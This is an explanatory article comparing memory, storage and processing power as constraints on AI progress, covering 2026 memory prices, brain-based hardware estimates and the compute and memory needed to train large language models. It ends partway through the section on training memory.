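# Data storage or processing power: which constraint on AI progress is likely to bind first

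## What do storage, memory, processing power and funding mean here?

Building and running an AI system takes machines that do arithmetic, machines that hold data, and money to buy both. Since the 1980s, forecasters of human-level AI (AI able to do the mental work of a competent person across nearly all fields) have asked which of these would hold it back, and most have said processing power. The question became more pressing in 2025 and 2026, when memory chips ran short and rose in price.

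Most of the AI systems at issue today are language models. A language model consists largely of parameters, adjustable numbers that hold its knowledge and skill, and the biggest models have trillions of them. It reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Training sets the parameters by repeatedly running data through the model, measuring its errors, and adjusting the numbers to reduce them. Inference means running the finished model, for instance when a chatbot answers a question.

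### Processing power

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for numbers with a decimal point. Processing power, or compute, can mean the number of these operations a machine does each second (FLOP/s) or the total it does over a whole job (FLOP). Trade literature often writes the rate as FLOPS and the total as FLOPs, which are easy to confuse.

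NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, lists its HGX Vera Rubin NVL8 server, which has eight Rubin processors, at 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 8-bit calculations. The server could therefore do at most 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in a day. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Assuming they do useful work 40% of the time, the daily total would be about 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

For training, the total amount of computation matters most, and a developer with half the machines can in principle reach the same total in twice the time. For inference, the rate of computation matters more, because a chatbot's user will not wait twice as long for each sentence.

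A figure in FLOP/s also means little without the number format. The same server reaches 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in inference with 4-bit numbers, 3.2 × 10¹⁶ with 16-bit numbers and about 10¹⁵ with ordinary 32-bit numbers, a nearly 400-fold difference. The research institute Epoch AI gives the rule of thumb that halving the precision roughly doubles the speed (*What you need to know about AI chips*, 2026). Chip designers have already used up most of that gain by shrinking formats from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

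### Storage, memory and bandwidth

"Storage" in the everyday sense means persistent storage, the hard disks and flash drives that keep their contents when the power goes off. It is cheap but slow, and a processor cannot calculate directly on the data held there. The data must first be loaded into working memory, which consists of DRAM chips. These are much faster than storage, but they cost far more per byte and lose their contents without power. AI servers use two kinds of DRAM: ordinary DRAM for the server's general-purpose processor, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM mounted right beside the AI chip.

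Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can move between memory and processor. A server can have plenty of memory and still leave its processors idle if data arrives too slowly. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Fabric*, treat persistent storage, ordinary DRAM and HBM as one supply chain. Parameters and intermediate results have to travel along it into HBM before any computation starts, so a slow link anywhere leaves the processors idle. They also argue that data movement, rather than raw compute, governs the performance of large systems. They work for a server maker and are presenting a new way of connecting chips, so their claim should be treated with some caution. But Epoch AI, which sells no hardware, also finds that bandwidth, rather than compute, often limits inference.

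The table below gives capacities and speeds for the chain in a current server. The HBM and DRAM capacities come from the HGX Vera Rubin NVL8. Its HBM bandwidth is shown as a range because NVIDIA lists 176 terabytes per second for that machine and 160 for the closely related DGX Rubin NVL8. The flash capacity comes from the preceding generation's server, the DGX B300, for which NVIDIA lists eight drives of 3.84 TB. Hard disks usually sit in separate cabinets, so that row describes one drive. The flash and disk speeds are rules of thumb for good current drives, about 14 gigabytes per second for a flash drive and 0.3 for a hard disk, not published figures for these machines.

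Memory makers quote prices per gigabit, and a terabyte is 8,000 gigabits. The HBM price is an estimate by the market research firm TrendForce, from IT之家's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌，通用 DRAM 价格仍维持上行* (2026). The price range for ordinary DRAM comes from TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. The low end is an average of $1.90 per gigabit across all DRAM, from the research firm Counterpoint, and the high end is a contract price of $48 for a 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the standard server type. The Vera Rubin server uses a low-power variety, whose price may differ. Flash and disk prices come from Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* (2026).

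| Layer | Capacity | Bandwidth | Price per terabyte | Date and source of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2.3 TB | 160–176 TB/s | about $16,400 | 2026, IT之家 |
| Ordinary DRAM | 1.5 TB | 1.2 TB/s | about $15,200–24,000 | July–September 2026, TechRadar |
| Flash | 31 TB | about 0.1 TB/s | about $750 | August 2026, Tom's Hardware |
| Hard disk (one drive) | 30 TB | about 0.0003 TB/s | about $40 | August 2026, Tom's Hardware |

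Reading 2.3 TB, enough to fill the server's HBM, takes about 14 milliseconds from HBM, two seconds from ordinary DRAM, about twenty seconds from flash and more than two hours from a single disk. Even hundreds of disks working in parallel would be slower than the DRAM in one server.

Capacity and bandwidth can also change independently between generations. The DGX B300 already had 2.3 TB of HBM, with a bandwidth of 62 TB/s according to NVIDIA's datasheet. The Rubin servers have the same capacity but more than two and a half times the bandwidth. Comparing servers by FLOP/s alone misses such changes. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an index of inference performance that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while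 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

Surprisingly, HBM, the most specialised memory in the table, costs no more per terabyte than ordinary DRAM. In the second quarter of 2025, the previous type of HBM still cost more than four times as much as DDR5, according to Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025). Ordinary DRAM prices then rose sharply, while the price of HBM, which suppliers usually sell on longer contracts, adjusted more slowly, as The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026) explains. The gap may well reopen, because TrendForce expects the current type of HBM to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24,000 to $44,000 per terabyte.

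The flash and disk prices are the least certain. They come from an index published by VDURA, which sells systems mixing flash with disks and so benefits when all-flash systems look expensive. A report on the Russian site iXBT, *SSD на 256 ГБ за год подорожал в 4 раза* (2026), puts the contract price of a 512 GB flash drive at $252 in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $490 per terabyte, well below VDURA's figure, though for a much smaller drive. Flash prices may also be near their peak. TechRadar's *NAND prices could finally be set to fall* (2026) reports that spot prices (for immediate purchase) had fallen about 20% since October, while contract prices, which cover most sales and lag behind spot prices, were still rising. Even with these uncertainties, a terabyte of working memory costs hundreds of times as much as a terabyte of disk.

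Storage capacity is different from the supply of useful data. Plain English text takes roughly four bytes per token, so a single 30 TB disk, at $1,216, could hold over seven trillion tokens. Copying its contents to a second disk would cost another $1,216 and give a model nothing new to learn from. When researchers worry that AI will run out of data, they mean training data, and buying more disks doesn't increase the supply of it.

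### Binding constraints

Funding is the money a company can commit to this hardware. Most of it appears in the accounts as capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, data centres and power supply. Funding matters through what it buys, and prices determine how much it can buy.

An input is the binding constraint when more of it would raise output and more of the others would not. The simplest case is production in fixed proportions, where every unit of output needs a set amount of each input. Then

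$$\text{output} = \min\left(\frac{x_1}{a_1}, \frac{x_2}{a_2}, \ldots\right)$$

where $x_1$ is the amount of the first input available and $a_1$ the amount that one unit of output needs, and so on for the other inputs. The smallest ratio sets the output. Epoch AI describes the production of AI chips in much the same way: it grows only as fast as the slowest link in the supply chain.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company builds servers. Each server needs eight processors at $40,000 apiece and 2.5 TB of memory at $16,000 per terabyte, so it costs $360,000. The company can obtain 800 processors and 150 TB of memory, and it has $28.8 million.

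- The processors suffice for 800 / 8 = 100 servers.
- The memory suffices for 150 / 2.5 = 60 servers.
- The money suffices for $28.8 million / $360,000 = 80 servers.

The company builds only 60 servers because memory binds. Doubling the number of processors would not change that, and neither would a larger budget, since $7.2 million is already unspent. If the memory makers offer another 100 TB, there is enough memory for 100 servers, but the company can afford only 80, so the budget now binds. If investors then raise the budget to $36 million, the company builds 100 servers and uses up all three inputs. No single input then binds, and building more servers would require more of all three.

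Fixed proportions are a simplification, because engineers can change the mix of inputs. TrendForce reports, in 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* (2026), that chip designers are considering HBM stacks of eight memory layers for 2027 instead of the planned twelve, so that the same output of HBM can equip more processors. In the formula, they would be reducing $a$ for memory because they cannot raise $x$. Each processor would get less memory, and each gigabit would cost perhaps 10 to 20% more, since every stack needs a base chip regardless of how many layers it has.

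### Shortages that show up as prices

In the example, the memory makers kept their price at $16,000 per terabyte and ran out of memory to sell. Sellers in a tight market usually raise the price instead. Suppose they raise it to $64,000. The memory in each server now costs $160,000 and the whole server $480,000, so the company's $28.8 million buys 60 servers. That is the same number of servers as before, with the same 150 TB of memory, but this time no seller has turned the company away. It has spent its whole budget, and the $7.2 million it previously had left over has gone to the memory makers. The finance director would see this as a funding problem, although the cause is still a lack of memory.

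Whether money binds therefore depends on whether we mean one company's output or that of AI as a whole. If this company gets more money, it will build more servers, mostly by outbidding other buyers for memory. If every company gets more money while factories make the same number of chips, the main effect is a higher price. For AI as a whole, money is the binding constraint only if more of it would lead to more hardware within the period that matters. It may do so over several years, since high prices pay for new factories, but it mostly cannot within a few months.

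The DRAM market of 2026 resembles the example. According to Counterpoint figures reported by TechRadar, worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter rose 369% from a year earlier, to just under $200 billion, while the quantity of memory shipped rose only about 4%. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) gives a similar total of more than $192 billion. The shortage of hard disks takes both forms at once. Seagate and Western Digital have told investors that their data-centre disks are sold out through 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. A new customer therefore cannot get the $1,216 price and has to buy on the spot market, where one analyst puts the premium at 30 to 40%.

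The same effect shows in the spending of the largest buyers. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will take 47% of the major cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when total capex grows by another 50%. If the 2026 total is 100, DRAM and flash take 47 and everything else gets 53. In 2027 the total is 150, DRAM and flash take 102, and everything else gets 48. On these estimates, the cloud companies would spend 50% more overall but have slightly less left for processors, buildings and power than the year before. The forecast dates from August and depends heavily on future prices. By November, TrendForce expected flash prices to start falling in the second quarter of 2027, which would lower the share, but it still expected no fall in ordinary DRAM prices before the end of that year.

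## What did estimates based on the human brain say would arrive first?

The human brain is the only example of human-level intelligence, so forecasters have used it to estimate how much hardware a machine would need. They estimate how much a brain stores and how fast it computes, then use price trends to predict when a computer with the same capacities will become affordable. Three works published between 2008 and 2015 considered both storage and processing this way, and all three treated processing as harder to obtain.

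### How much a brain stores

One way to estimate the brain's storage is to measure what people remember. Landauer (1986) did this in *How Much Do People Remember?* by working out how fast people take in information and how fast they lose it. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the procedure. In the experiments Landauer reviewed, people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes to days later they took a test, often with true/false or multiple-choice questions, so that even a vague memory would raise the score. Many experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, and the difference between the two groups showed how much the first group had retained. Landauer converted this difference into bits and divided it by the time spent studying, which gave close to two bits per second for every kind of material.

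Two bits per second over 35 years of waking life comes to about 1.5 × 10⁹ bits. Forgetting reduces this to about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, which would easily fit on a memory stick. Merkle thinks the figure is probably right only to within a factor of ten, and notes that it excludes skills such as riding a bicycle.

The other way to estimate the brain's storage capacity is to count its synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. Experience makes each synapse stronger or weaker. Merkle cites counts of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses in a human brain. If each can take one of several distinguishable strengths, the storage capacity is the number of synapses times the number of bits per synapse.

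Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured the second number in rats. They used electron microscope images of the hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories, to find places where one neuron's output fibre touched the same branch of another neuron twice. These paired synapses have had the same history of signals, so they should have the same strength, and any difference between them shows how precisely the brain sets it. Bartol and colleagues could not measure strength directly, so they measured the volume of the small bump on which each synapse sits, which correlates closely with strength.

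Across 17 pairs from three rats, the typical variation within a pair was 8.3%, whereas volumes in the whole sample ranged 60-fold. The number of distinguishable sizes that fit into that range is

$$N = \frac{\ln 60}{\ln(1 + 2 \times 0.083 \times z)} \approx 26$$

where $z \approx 1.015$ sets the steps far enough apart that an observer would assign a synapse to the right step 69% of the time. Choosing among 26 sizes takes log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. With 10¹⁴ synapses, the brain would hold 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 59 TB. Merkle's range of synapse counts gives 6 to 590 TB.

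The sample was small and came from one region of a rat's brain, but a later analysis changed the estimate very little. *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, by Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, replaced the 69% threshold with a method from information theory. It counted 24 distinct synapse sizes in the same region, which allows at most 4.6 bits per synapse.

A more serious doubt is whether a brain can use all those bits. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that counting the states of a synapse gives only an upper bound, which an observer could reach by inspecting every synapse directly. A brain has to retrieve its memories through the firing of neurons, and some of the information may be lost on the way. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reviewed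 earlier work on this question in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a plan for building a computer model detailed enough to reproduce what a particular brain does. They reported that theoretical models of memory networks store slightly under one bit per synapse, and that a model fitted to one type of neuron in the cerebellum suggests 0.25 bits. At 0.25 bits each, 10¹⁴ synapses hold only about 3 TB.

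Copying a particular brain takes more storage than this, because the copy must also record which neurons each synapse connects. Sandberg and Bostrom list an estimate by John Fiala in which each synapse needs 48 bits to identify it, 36 bits for each of the two neurons, and 8 bits for its state (its strength), which is a sixteenth of the total. In *On human nanoscale synaptome*, Nowinski (2024) distinguishes three such records: one lists only the connections, a second adds the position of each synapse, and a third also adds its dimensions.

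The synapse count gives a figure of 59 TB, almost half a million times Landauer's. They could both be right, because Landauer measured what people had learned, while the synapse count measures the capacity of the tissue. Landauer speculated that people can recall facts so flexibly because the brain has far more capacity than it needs to store them. An AI model with a trillion one-byte parameters takes up 1 TB, which is 8,000 times Landauer's figure and about a sixtieth of the synapse-based one. The storage a human-level machine needs therefore depends heavily on whether it must hold only what a person has learned or must also have the spare capacity.

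### How much processing a brain does

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the fullest review of processing estimates. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He considers four methods of making these estimates.

The "mechanistic" method adds up the operations needed to model the brain's signalling. Sandberg and Bostrom give a formula for the cost of simulating one second of activity when the computer updates every neuron at regular intervals:

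$$\text{operations} = c_U \frac{N}{\Delta t} + c_P F N p$$

The first term is the processing needed to update the neurons. The computer updates each of the $N$ neurons every $\Delta t$ seconds, and each update takes $c_U$ operations. The second term is the processing needed to pass signals between neurons. Each neuron fires $F$ times a second, each firing reaches $p$ synapses, and passing a signal across one synapse takes $c_P$ operations.

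Simulating 10¹¹ neurons with 10,000 synapses each, firing once a second and updated every millisecond, involves 10¹⁴ neuron updates and 10¹⁵ signals per second. If an update takes 10 operations and a signal takes one, the total is 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If each neuron instead has to be modelled as 10,000 separate compartments, each updated every tenth of a millisecond with 1,000 operations per update, the updates alone require 10²² FLOP/s. That is five million times the first estimate, for the same brain and firing rate.

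The "functional" method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, chose the retina, which detects edges and movement before signals leave the eye. He estimated that software doing the same work would take about 10⁹ instructions per second, and multiplied this by 100,000 to get 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Merkle also scaled up from the retina and got 10¹² to 10¹⁴. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because it is unclear how much computation fully reproducing the retina would take, and the rest of the brain may work quite differently. Some recent neural-network models of retinal neurons suggest higher numbers, though he considers them weak evidence.

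The "limit" method uses physics to cap the number of operations the brain can perform per second. Landauer's principle (named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, not the psychologist) sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can perform no more than that many operations per second. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher. He only briefly discusses the "communication" method, which infers computing capacity from how much information moves around the brain, and he did not check its estimates.

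He concludes that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is a plausible range for what would suffice. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is required. These estimates assume the right software, which may be very hard to create.

Other published estimates vary much more, from 10¹² (Merkle) to 10²⁸ operations per second in the list that Sandberg and Bostrom compiled. They vary mostly because researchers disagree about which parts of the brain do the computing. The highest figure comes from treating each unit of the microtubules, tiny tubes inside the cell, as a switch that can change every nanosecond. An estimate of 10²³ comes from counting individual protein molecules, while estimates based on synapses mostly fall between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸.

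Neuroscientists cannot yet settle the matter. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation of the worm *C. elegans* that behaved like the real animal across a wide range of situations, even though it has only 302 neurons and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. He found that experts' answers depended heavily on where they placed the burden of proof. Some start from simple models that have had some success and want evidence before adding detail. Others assume that the biological detail matters until someone shows it can be left out.

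For his figures, Carlsmith also assumed that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its processors busy. He knew this was a strong assumption, and one of his examples is an early simulation at the scale of a human brain, which Eugene Izhikevich ran in 2005 with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses. Storing the synapses would have taken about 10,000 TB of memory, more than Izhikevich had, so his program regenerated the connections as required. Simulating one second of brain activity took 27 processors 50 days.

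### The 2015 price comparison

*Cost of human-level information storage* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, assumes that a brain holds 10 to 100 TB and that storage costs $30 per terabyte. The total is $300 to $3,000, or $0.007 to $0.07 an hour over five years. AI Impacts estimates that matching the brain's processing costs $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, which would make it roughly 70,000 to 20 million times as expensive as storage.

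One problem with this comparison is that the processing figure comes from a benchmark called TEPS (traversed edges per second), which measures how fast a computer can follow links through a large network of data. AI Impacts describes it as a measure of communication rather than computation, so the high price reflects the difficulty of moving data at least as much as the cost of arithmetic. The estimates AI Impacts reports for computation range from $3 to $1 trillion an hour, which is too wide to rank processing against storage.

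The second problem is that $30 per terabyte is the price of disk, which suits an archive, whereas a brain uses its stored information all the time. If neurons fire about once a second on average, each synapse carries about one signal per second. A computer doing the same work has to read its entire store every second, which for 10 to 100 TB requires a bandwidth of 10 to 100 TB/s.

A current hard disk holds 30 TB but reads only about 0.0003 TB/s. Reading 10 TB every second would take 33,000 disks in parallel, costing about $40 million, and reading 100 TB would take 330,000 disks and $400 million. The 33,000 disks would have 100,000 times the capacity the system needed. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be far cheaper. At the 2026 price of about $16,400 per terabyte, 10 to 100 TB costs $164,000 to $1.64 million, or $4 to $37 an hour over five years. It would also be more than fast enough, since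 a current AI server can read its whole HBM about 70 times a second.

With this correction, storage costs more than 500 times what AI Impacts estimated. That is still well below $4,700 an hour, but above the bottom of the range for computation. The correction mixes 2026 memory prices with 2015 processing prices, and both have changed since, so it can only show that the ranking was much less secure than a ratio of millions made it look.

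A system might not need to read all its stored data every second. A person crossing the road does not recall every childhood holiday, and a computer could keep rarely used facts on disk. This is harder for a faithful copy of a brain, because the same synapses hold the memories and process the signals.

### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom asked when a project with $1 million could afford to emulate a human brain in real time. Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs, so they gave a separate answer for each of several levels. The spiking neural network level treats each neuron as a simple unit that fires when its inputs are strong enough. The electrophysiology level divides neurons into compartments and tracks the electrical state of each compartment. Finer levels add the chemistry inside the cells, first the small molecules involved in metabolism and then the proteins.

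| Level of detail | Storage | Affordable in | Processing | Affordable in (commodity trend) | Affordable in (supercomputer trend) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 50 TB | already in 2008 | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2023 | 2008 |
| Spiking neural network | 8,000 TB | 2019 | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | 10,000 TB | 2019 | 10²² FLOP/s | 2068 | 2033 |
| Metabolism | 10⁶ TB | 2029 | 10²⁵ FLOP/s | 2087 | 2044 |
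| Proteins | 10⁷ TB | 2034 | 10²⁶ FLOP/s | 2093 | 2048 |

Simulating the brain's electrophysiology rather than a spiking network takes only a quarter more storage but 10,000 times as much processing. The spiking network stores 8 bytes for each of 10¹⁵ connections, and the electrophysiological model stores ten one-byte variables for each of 10¹⁵ compartments. But the computer has to update the electrophysiological variables ten times as often, and each update takes far more arithmetic, so processing is more likely to be the constraint in a more detailed simulation.

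The dates depend on price trends. Sandberg and Bostrom found that working memory per dollar had grown tenfold every 4.8 years. Processing per dollar had grown tenfold every 6.4 years for commodity computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. Disk capacity per dollar had grown fastest, tenfold every 3.5 years since about 1980, but they used the memory trend for their storage dates. This was sensible because an emulation has to reach its data quickly.

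They also calculated that, on these trends, a project with $1 billion instead of $1 million could have the memory 14.4 years earlier and the processing 11 to 19 years earlier. Overall, they thought that computers would be able to hold the brain's full wiring in working memory within the foreseeable future, and that running the emulation in real time was the more serious problem. They named computing power and funding for brain-scanning facilities among the factors most likely to hold back large simulations.

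They did see a problem with memory speed. Access times had improved tenfold only every 19 years for working memory and every 29 years for disk, much more slowly than capacity, so reading everything in storage would take longer and longer. They suggested using many processors, each with its own memory, instead of a few very powerful ones.

Two of the processing figures need correcting. For a spiking network, the roadmap assumes 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations for each, and 1,000 steps per second, which multiply to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, not 10¹⁸. The larger problem is with the supercomputer dates, which match an extrapolation from Roadrunner, a Los Alamos machine that passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008. Roadrunner cost about $100 million, a hundred times the budget in question. Sandberg and Bostrom's own formula for supercomputer prices puts 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for $1 million in 2026, not 2019, and 10²² in about 2041,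 not 2033. With these dates, storage comes first at both levels by a clear margin.

### The 2014 simulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, asked which of several technologies would arrive last. His model generated 100,000 possible futures, each with a randomly drawn level of required detail, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for computing prices. It also drew dates for the arrival of a scanner able to record a whole brain and of enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working program. Emulation became possible once the last of these requirements was met.

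In the model, hardware came last in 56% of futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Half of the futures that reached emulation did so before 2064. Storage could not come last because the model did not include it. Sandberg explained in a note that storage would very likely be adequate many years before processing power for emulation at the same level of detail.

The percentages depend heavily on the data. When Sandberg used a different historical series for computing prices, hardware came last in only 32% of cases and neuroscience in 51%. He says most of the other inputs were his own guesses and recommends treating the predictions very skeptically. The model is useful for exploring assumptions, but it provides no independent evidence that storage would be ready first, a conclusion that came from the roadmap's price trends.

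### How the price forecasts turned out

The roadmap's storage forecast amounts to a price. Buying 8,000 TB for $1 million means paying $125 per terabyte, which it expected by 2019.

Disk reached that price early. AI Impacts was already using $30 per terabyte in 2015, which puts the cost of 8,000 TB at $240,000. Disk prices have since stopped falling, and at the August 2026 price of about $40 per terabyte, the same capacity costs $320,000. If the earlier trend had continued from 2015, a terabyte would now cost about two cents. The 2015 and 2026 prices may not cover the same kind of drive, and 2026 is a year of shortage, but neither could explain the gap between two cents and $40.

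The forecast was about working memory, whose price never fell close to the predicted level. At the 2026 price of $15,200 to $24,000 per terabyte, 8,000 TB of ordinary DRAM costs $122 million to $192 million. The shortage explains part of this high price. Counterpoint's revenue and shipment figures imply that the average price of DRAM rose about 4.5-fold in a year, so it must have been about $3,400 per terabyte in 2025. Even then, six years after the forecast date, memory cost 27 times as much as Sandberg and Bostrom had expected for 2019.

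The processing forecasts did better, although the result depends on the number format. Carlsmith's review gives prices for 2020, when NVIDIA's V100 chip offered about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for about $10,000. That is about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, compared with the 1.8 × 10¹⁰ predicted by the roadmap's supercomputer trend. But the V100 reached this speed with 16-bit numbers. With 64-bit numbers, which supercomputer rankings use, it reached about 7 × 10¹² FLOP/s. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku offered 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers for about $1 billion, including development costs.

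| | Tenfold improvement per dollar, as of 2008 | Roadmap's trend | Later price or performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | every 4.8 years | $125 per TB in 2019 | about $3,400 in 2025, $15,200–24,000 in 2026 |
| Processing, supercomputer trend | every 3.7 years | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar in 2020 | 10¹⁰ (V100, 16-bit) |
| Processing, commodity trend | every 6.4 years | 2.6 × 10⁸ FLOP/s per dollar in 2020 | 7 × 10⁸ (V100, 64-bit), 4 × 10⁸ (Fugaku) |

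Progress was slightly faster than the slow trend for 64-bit numbers and nearly matched the fast trend for 16-bit numbers. The roadmap allots only one byte to most of the quantities it stores, so low precision might be enough for an emulation. If so, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would have cost about $100 million in V100 chips in 2020. That is a hundred times the stated budget but the same as Roadrunner's cost, so the date of 2019 was nearly right for a project of that size.

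Processing therefore became cheaper much faster than memory did. The roadmap's trend line implies a memory price of about $25,000 per terabyte in 2008. By 2025 the price had fallen to about a seventh of that, but the shortage then reversed most or all of the drop. Processing per dollar grew roughly a thousandfold between Roadrunner and the V100, or about 70-fold when measured with 64-bit numbers.

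### What a brain-sized system would run out of today

Because the two prices diverged, the old ranking may no longer hold. The table below converts each brain estimate into a number of current servers. It uses NVIDIA's HGX Vera Rubin NVL8, which has 2.3 TB of HBM and reaches 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Landauer's estimate of stored information and the one based on the synapse count have no matching processing estimate, so the table pairs them with Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Moravec estimated both storage and processing.

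| Estimate | Storage | Servers to hold it | Processing | Servers to compute it | Runs out first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned information (Landauer) | 0.000125 TB | 0.00005 | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 0.03 | processing |
| 10¹⁴ synapses at 4.7 bits | 59 TB | 26 | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 0.03 | memory |
| Moravec | 100 TB | 43 | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 0.003 | memory |
| Spiking neural network | 8,000 TB | 3,500 | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 31 | memory |
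| Electrophysiology | 10,000 TB | 4,300 | 10²² FLOP/s | 310,000 | processing |

Memory runs out first in three of the five cases. For a spiking network, the gap is a factor of more than 100, or about 11 if the processing requirement is 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, as the roadmap's own inputs imply. Chips that do useful work only 40% of the time would narrow the gap further but not close it. If an emulation needs electrophysiology, processing runs out first by a factor of about 70. Sandberg's 2014 model sampled levels of detail around electrophysiology, so leaving out storage probably made little difference to most of its results, though it would matter in futures where a coarser model is enough.

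Bandwidth would run out before capacity in only one of the three cases below. Holding the data takes 3,500 servers. If each connection of a spiking network carries one signal per second and the program reads only the connections in use, it needs 8,000 TB/s, which about 50 servers can supply. Updating every synapse a hundred times a second, as Fiala's estimate assumes, takes 256,000 TB/s, or about 1,500 servers. Only a program that read every connection every millisecond would need more servers for bandwidth than for capacity, at 8 million TB/s and about 50,000 servers. These counts leave out the traffic between servers, which Sandberg and Bostrom describe as a major bottleneck when large simulations run on many processors.

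AI servers have a lot of processing power for each byte of memory because that suits AI models. Moravec's estimates imply about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, about 14,000 times the Rubin server's ratio. An engineer building a machine for brain emulation would add cheaper, slower memory and leave out some of the processors. This would waste less processing power, but the machine would still need 8,000 TB of memory, which would cost at least $122 million in 2026 even as ordinary DRAM. The 31 servers would also exceed the roadmap's $1 million, since their HBM alone costs about $1.2 million.

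An AI system does not have to copy anyone's neurons, so for AI in general, the choice between the first two rows of the table matters most. If the system needs only as much information as Landauer found that people learn, memory is almost no constraint and processing binds first. If it needs a store comparable to the brain's synapses, memory runs out long before processing. Today's largest models, with trillions of parameters, already store thousands of times more than Landauer's figure, which suggests that the first row is too low for AI as it is currently built.

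## How much storage and processing does training a large model take?

An existing AI model's parameter count and the number of tokens in its training text are enough to estimate the processing and most of the storage used to train it, so there is no need for estimates based on the brain.

### Why training takes six operations per parameter per token

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. Training handles each token in two passes. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. The computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter.

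The backward pass traces the prediction error back through the model, from the last layer to the first. At each layer the computer does two calculations, each as large as the one in the forward pass. One finds the gradients, which show how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. The other finds how the error would change with the layer's inputs, because the layer before needs that result for its own gradients. The backward pass therefore takes 4 FLOP per parameter, and the two passes together take 6. For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, the total is

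$$C \approx 6ND$$

*CWM* (2025), Meta's paper on a model for writing code, gives this derivation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used the same rule.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. According to *CWM*, attention adds $6SdL$ FLOP per token, where $S$ is the number of tokens in the context, $d$ is how many numbers represent each token, and $L$ is the number of layers. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, with 126 layers and 16,384 numbers per token, this adds about 4% with a context of 8,192 tokens and 67% with one of 131,072. Developers usually save long contexts for the end of training, so the rule works well for the run as a whole.

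Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters to process any given token. *UberWeb* (2026), which estimates the training compute of a range of open models, counts only these active parameters in $N$, but the computer still has to store all the model's parameters.

### What a training run has to store

During training, the parameters take up only a small part of the memory. The computer also stores a gradient for each parameter and the records of the optimiser, the program that decides how far to adjust each parameter. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages per parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers for speed, but the computer also keeps a 32-bit copy of the parameters, because rounding to 16 bits would erase many small adjustments.

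*ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into memory, puts the total at 16 bytes per parameter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same figure.

| Item | Bytes per parameter | For 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, 16-bit | 2 | 0.81 TB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 0.81 TB |
| Parameters, 32-bit copy | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Adam's two averages, 32-bit | 8 | 3.24 TB |
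| Total | 16 | 6.48 TB |

Memory must also hold the activations, which are the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass will need. Their size depends on how many tokens the computer processes at once, so they don't take up a fixed number of bytes per parameter. Developers short of memory can discard activations and recompute them later.

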